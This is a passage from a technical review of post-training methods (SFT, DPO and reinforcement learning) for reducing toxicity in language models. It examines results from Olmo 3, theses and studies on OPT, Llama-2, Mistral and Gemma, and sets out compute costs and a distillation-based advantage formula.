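DPO can improve a model when further SFT no longer helps. The *Olmo 3* developers found that more SFT on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made their model worse. The same kind of text helped when they paired it with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used DPO. Similarly, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the preferred completions helped reduce toxicity only when contrasted with the rejected ones.

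### Tests of SFT followed by DPO

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and the two combined on OPT-350M, the base model that Hong and colleagues had used. All versions used HH-RLHF, the general preference dataset with little information about toxicity. SFT made two passes over the data, but memory was short, so DPO made only one and trained adapters. In the test, each model answered 50 prompts containing "kill", "murder" or "rape" and 50 ordinary ones.

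| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

The study's abstract describes the combination as best on every measure, but SFT alone produced harmless answers more often. With 50 prompts per column, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the differences in harmlessness could easily be due to chance. SFT clearly improved helpfulness, but it is unclear whether adding DPO improved it further. Both scores came from the same general reward model, with a cut-off of −3 for harmless answers and −2 for helpful ones, so "harmless" here largely measures overall quality. The experiment provides weak evidence about combining the methods and almost no evidence about toxicity.

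Byun's master's thesis at Seoul National University is more useful because it measured toxicity on a large set of prompts. Byun trained the 7-billion-parameter base versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma, first with SFT on 67,502 instructions and then with DPO on 10,000 pairs. The instructions combined ordinary tasks with material on bias and ethics and refusals of toxic requests. Many of the pairs preferred a sentence that contradicts a stereotype to one that repeats it. Each model continued about 99,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once, and the table gives the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective:

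| Model | Base | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.46% | 3.61% | 2.39% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.57% | 1.25% | 0.45% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.97% | 4.10% | 1.55% |

Both stages reduced toxicity in every model, and chance is an unlikely explanation with so many prompts. SFT's share of the total reduction varied widely, from 84% in Mistral to 41% in Llama-2 and 25% in Gemma. Gemma was the only model for which Byun used adapters during SFT, which may be one reason SFT did less there.

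The thesis did not test DPO alone or a second round of SFT, so it doesn't show whether DPO was the best use of the second stage. Byun did try Hong and colleagues' method, ORPO, on the 10,000 pairs alone. ORPO reduced toxicity less than the two stages together, but it trained on far less data. Byun did not assess fluency, relevance or accuracy, so some of the low toxicity could have come from poor or evasive text.

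### Training sequences of released models

The *Olmo 3* report gives an unusually complete account of how developers combine the methods. Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons before it answers, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with a modified form of GRPO. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a general safety evaluation after each stage:

| Stage | Training data | Safety prompts in the data | Safety score afterwards |
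|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 89,642 (4.0%) | 65.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 11,881 (5.9%) | 67.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | No separate category | 70.7 |

DPO raised the score by 1.9 points and reinforcement learning raised it by another 3.0, although the reinforcement learning prompts covered only mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. The second gain may have occurred because the language model that judged the chat answers rated safer replies higher, or because the trained model became better at applying what it had already learned. SFT's contribution is unknown because there is no score for the base model. The score is also not a toxicity rate, and Kini and colleagues found that training for reasoning can make abusive completions more common.

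In an early trial, adding safety examples to an SFT mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples did not harm general ability. The average over nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, probably because the original mixture contained little ordinary conversation.

For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, one SFT run took 256 processors for 36 hours, or 9,216 processor-hours. A DPO run took at most 1,152 processor-hours, since it used 64 processors and the whole search over learning rates lasted about 18 hours. Each pair takes more processing than an SFT example, but DPO took less overall because its dataset was less than a tenth as large. The team later continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, or 112,896 processor-hours. At the report's price of $2 an hour, the continued reinforcement learning cost about $226,000, the SFT run $18,000, and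 a DPO run at most $2,300. Detoxification alone would need much shorter completions and probably far less training.

Developers can also reduce training time by shortening the examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused *Olmo 3*'s DPO settings but limited examples to 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. The shorter limit left 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times faster, so a run took five hours on six processors.

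OLMo 2 went through the same three stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes using PPO with automatically checkable rewards for the smaller models, then GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model, for the 32-billion-parameter version. Neither algorithm used a toxicity scorer as a reward, so OLMo 2 is an example of PPO as a final stage but not as a detoxification method.

Lambert describes how DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to train R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, rather than using SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first used SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then SFT on about 800,000 filtered samples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences.

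Several developers in 2026 train specialist models and then combine their skills in one. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 used nine. The final model writes a completion, and a specialist acts as its teacher by assigning a probability to each token. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities can serve as the advantage in reinforcement learning:

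Â_t = ln π_teacher(y_t | earlier tokens) − ln π(y_t | earlier tokens)

If the final model gives the word "idiot" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the advantage is −3.9, and training makes the word less likely at that point. A detoxified specialist used as the teacher could in principle make the final model less toxic this way, without preference pairs or a toxicity scorer in the final stage. The developer would still have to detoxify the specialist first, and keeping a 7-billion-parameter teacher in memory would take another 14 GB.
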